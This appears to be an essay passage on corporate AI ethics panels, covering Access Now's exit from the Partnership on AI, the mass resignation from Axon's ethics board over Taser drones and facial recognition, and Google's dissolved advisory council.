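The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings companies, academics and civil society together to agree on good practice. Its founders included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. VentureBeat reported that by October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Companies help to fund it.

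When Access Now joined the Partnership, it called a "balanced mix of business and civil society representatives" essential. The Partnership had such a mix, at least by numbers, but Access Now left after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found the Partnership changing companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought the members disagreed so much that their joint publications were of little use to it.

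Access Now wanted red lines, human rights impact assessments and a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on face recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, sold the technology.

If the Partnership's members had to agree, a company that sells face recognition could have blocked a position, like the lone objector in the strictness model. But the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the organisation chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most impact. Despite its members' differences, it had taken a firm position against algorithms that assess defendants before trial. It rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a paper, so outsiders cannot tell whether sellers of face recognition blocked anything.

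Lyons answered the criticism by asking for patience. She said the Partnership had run programmes for only two years and some companies were already making different choices. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She would not name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, so her claim of influence is as hard to check as Access Now's claim that there was none.

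The departure does not seem to have hurt the Partnership much. The Partnership on AI says it later had more than 140 member organisations in 17 countries. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were still members when Access Now left, although all three had led or supported campaigns for bans on face recognition. Amazon and Microsoft had temporarily stopped selling the technology to American police that June, during mass protests and four months before the letter, so pressure from outside the Partnership had briefly achieved something close to what Access Now wanted.

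Access Now had stayed in the EU expert group despite similar objections. That group had a fixed task and advised an institution that could propose laws, whereas the Partnership's work was open-ended and its companies could ignore the results. In its letter, Access Now said that more governments were open to banning face recognition and that it wanted to work where it would have the most effect, so a resignation may mean only that a small organisation has found a better use for its time.

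### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells body cameras and Tasers to police forces. Its AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and two former police chiefs. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, who said the board was there to supply "police-skeptical" views. He added that if the board had power over the company, Axon would have to appoint more people sympathetic to the police.

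Smith was unusually open about a trade-off that other conveners may make quietly. A company can risk appointing critics as long as it is free to ignore them. Comparing the members of advisory and binding panels could therefore mislead, because the convener may have chosen them based on how much power the panel would have.

In 2021 Axon asked the board about a drone armed with a Taser. The members agreed to consider only a small pilot, in which police would use the drone where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of discussion that followed. The board drew up safeguards, including a lock that would stop the weapon from firing until a supervisor approved and a ban on drones that fire without a human decision. All but one member wanted elected lawmakers to approve any use. Even assuming that Axon would adopt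 every safeguard, the board then voted 8 to 4 against the pilot.

The four pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards made a trial in a few cities worth the risk. The eight accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that police forces would keep to the rules. The United States has about 18,000 forces that vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. A literature review that Axon had agreed to fund found only three studies that could show whether Tasers change how often police use force, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers and gun use did not fall, but incidents declined once Axon changed its training materials.

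The members largely disagreed about how far to trust the police, so the choice of members probably affected the vote. Smith said the former police chiefs supported the proposal. If Axon had replaced three of the eight opponents with supporters, the board would have backed the pilot by 7 to 5.

Less than three weeks after the vote, Axon told the board that it would announce Taser drones anyway, this time as a way to stop school shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and it had about two days to respond. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, repeatedly urged the company to wait. Smith made the announcement on 2 June 2022, and by 6 June nine members had resigned.

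The nine wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that the company had broken its commitment to consult them, and that it now planned the constant surveillance they had warned against for years. The eight members who voted against the pilot had won the vote, and at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it, so it is hard to dismiss the resignations as a protest by people who had lost an argument.

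Axon paused the project. Police Magazine reported that Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product". Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that he also said it was unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon was years from having anything to offer and had no need to rush past the board.

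The pause did not last. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes the following year, and later reports cover face recognition, which Axon had kept off its cameras in 2019 after the board's advice.

| Subject | While the board existed | After the resignations |
|---|---|---|
| Taser drones | Board opposed a small pilot; Axon announced a version for schools | Paused in June 2022; by mid-2023 Axon was exploring the idea again and had bought a drone maker, but had shipped no armed drones |
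| Face recognition on body cameras | Axon decided against it | Trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, in late 2025 |
| Published advice | Reports on Axon's website | Reports apparently removed; none published by the new council |
| Who led the advisers | A law professor | An Axon executive vice-president |

The new council, set up in September 2022, is made up of academics and community leaders. It advises on a limited number of products, and Axon describes it as independent. The company did not tell The Markup whether the council was advising on armed drones, and declined to make members available for interviews.

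The Edmonton trial shows that advice can lose its influence even after a company has followed it. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that Axon had stopped in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that the company still put ethics before deployment. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*. The old board might not have prevented the trial, since Axon could always overrule it, but it would probably have examined the plan and published its advice.

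### What leaving changes

Resigning influenced Axon after internal objections had failed. The company went ahead despite the vote and two days of private appeals, and stopped only after nine people resigned publicly. It was also under pressure from outside, where the announcement had already drawn a wave of criticism. Some shareholders later wanted the project abandoned too.

The members gave up their access in return for that pause. Their statement said they had valued seeing what police suppliers were planning because it let them warn lawmakers and the public early. None of the nine who resigned was listed as a former police chief, so the board's two former chiefs were apparently among the three members who stayed. Former chiefs would then have held two of three seats, up from two of 12, but the board disbanded soon afterwards. The resignations had removed most of the scepticism that Smith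 said the board was meant to provide.

A threat to leave avoids this drawback if it succeeds, as such threats reportedly did in the EU expert group in 2019. The Axon members had less leverage because the company could build a drone without them. Reporters Without Borders was in a similar position when it withdrew from drafting the EU code.

The people with the most leverage over a convener may not be on the panel. Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who was also in the EU group, had personally recommended that Google remove James, without success. Google needs its employees more than it needs any adviser, and it dissolved the whole council within days of their letter asking for James's removal. Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington told MIT Technology Review that Google already had a tremendous resource in many of its own employees. Dissolving the council also removed the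 six other remaining members, whom the employees had not opposed.

### The case for staying

Floridi called the choice of James "a grave error" but kept his seat. He argued that somebody had to challenge her, and that resigning before he had tried was probably not the best course. He would consider resigning later if he made no difference. He said he had not known who the other members would be when he accepted, so he could have left without seeming to go back on his word.

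Bryson had similar reasons. She told The Register that she would have tried to persuade James in their meetings, and she thought a council that included James might have been the least bad way to influence something important. After the council ended, she wrote that everyone would be less safe than if it had met, especially the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked it. That depends on whether Google would have listened to the council. Bryson said it was never going to control the company, though she found the people she spoke to at Google deeply worried about face recognition.

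Neither of them got to test the argument, but Axon's board did, for about four years, and the members who left did not regret having joined. They credited the board with keeping face recognition off Axon's cameras, getting a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn, and winning the company's support for laws on licence plate readers. If they had resigned the first time Axon rejected their advice, they might have achieved none of this. The Markup also quotes Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with the board, who considers it "very problematic" to rely on company-appointed boards at all, an objection that would apply even if Axon had kept every promise.

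### How far to trust resignations as evidence

Few people resign from panels, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Someone who is mildly disappointed will often finish the term or stop attending, and neither leaves a public trace. The three Axon members who stayed did not publish their reasons alongside the nine who resigned. A panel that nobody leaves may be working well, or its members may have expected little from it. When a convener dismisses its advisers, as the Trump administration has done with hundreds of scientists, their departure is not evidence of what they thought of the panel.

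People who leave also write their own explanations, and have reason to present the decision as a matter of principle. The Axon case is the best supported because much of the evidence does not depend on the departing members' word. Smith publicly acknowledged that the board had raised concerns and that he went ahead, and the members recorded their vote before the dispute began. Access Now's complaint about companies' attitudes has no such support, although Lyons conceded that change was slow. Acquisti gave almost no reason for his decision.

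Confidentiality agreements limit what former members can reveal. Friedman and colleagues had agreed not to disclose unannounced products, so they could discuss only what Axon had already made public about the drone. If the company had shelved the school plan or pursued it in secret, they could not have described it. Resignation letters are therefore likely to overrepresent disputes that a convener has already made public.

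Kelsey Piper of Vox, in an article excerpted by Boing Boing, suggested that Google's next council make specific recommendations in public and that the company say whether it had followed them and why. This would create a better record than departures do, because researchers could compare advice with decisions on every panel that worked this way, including those where all the members stayed.
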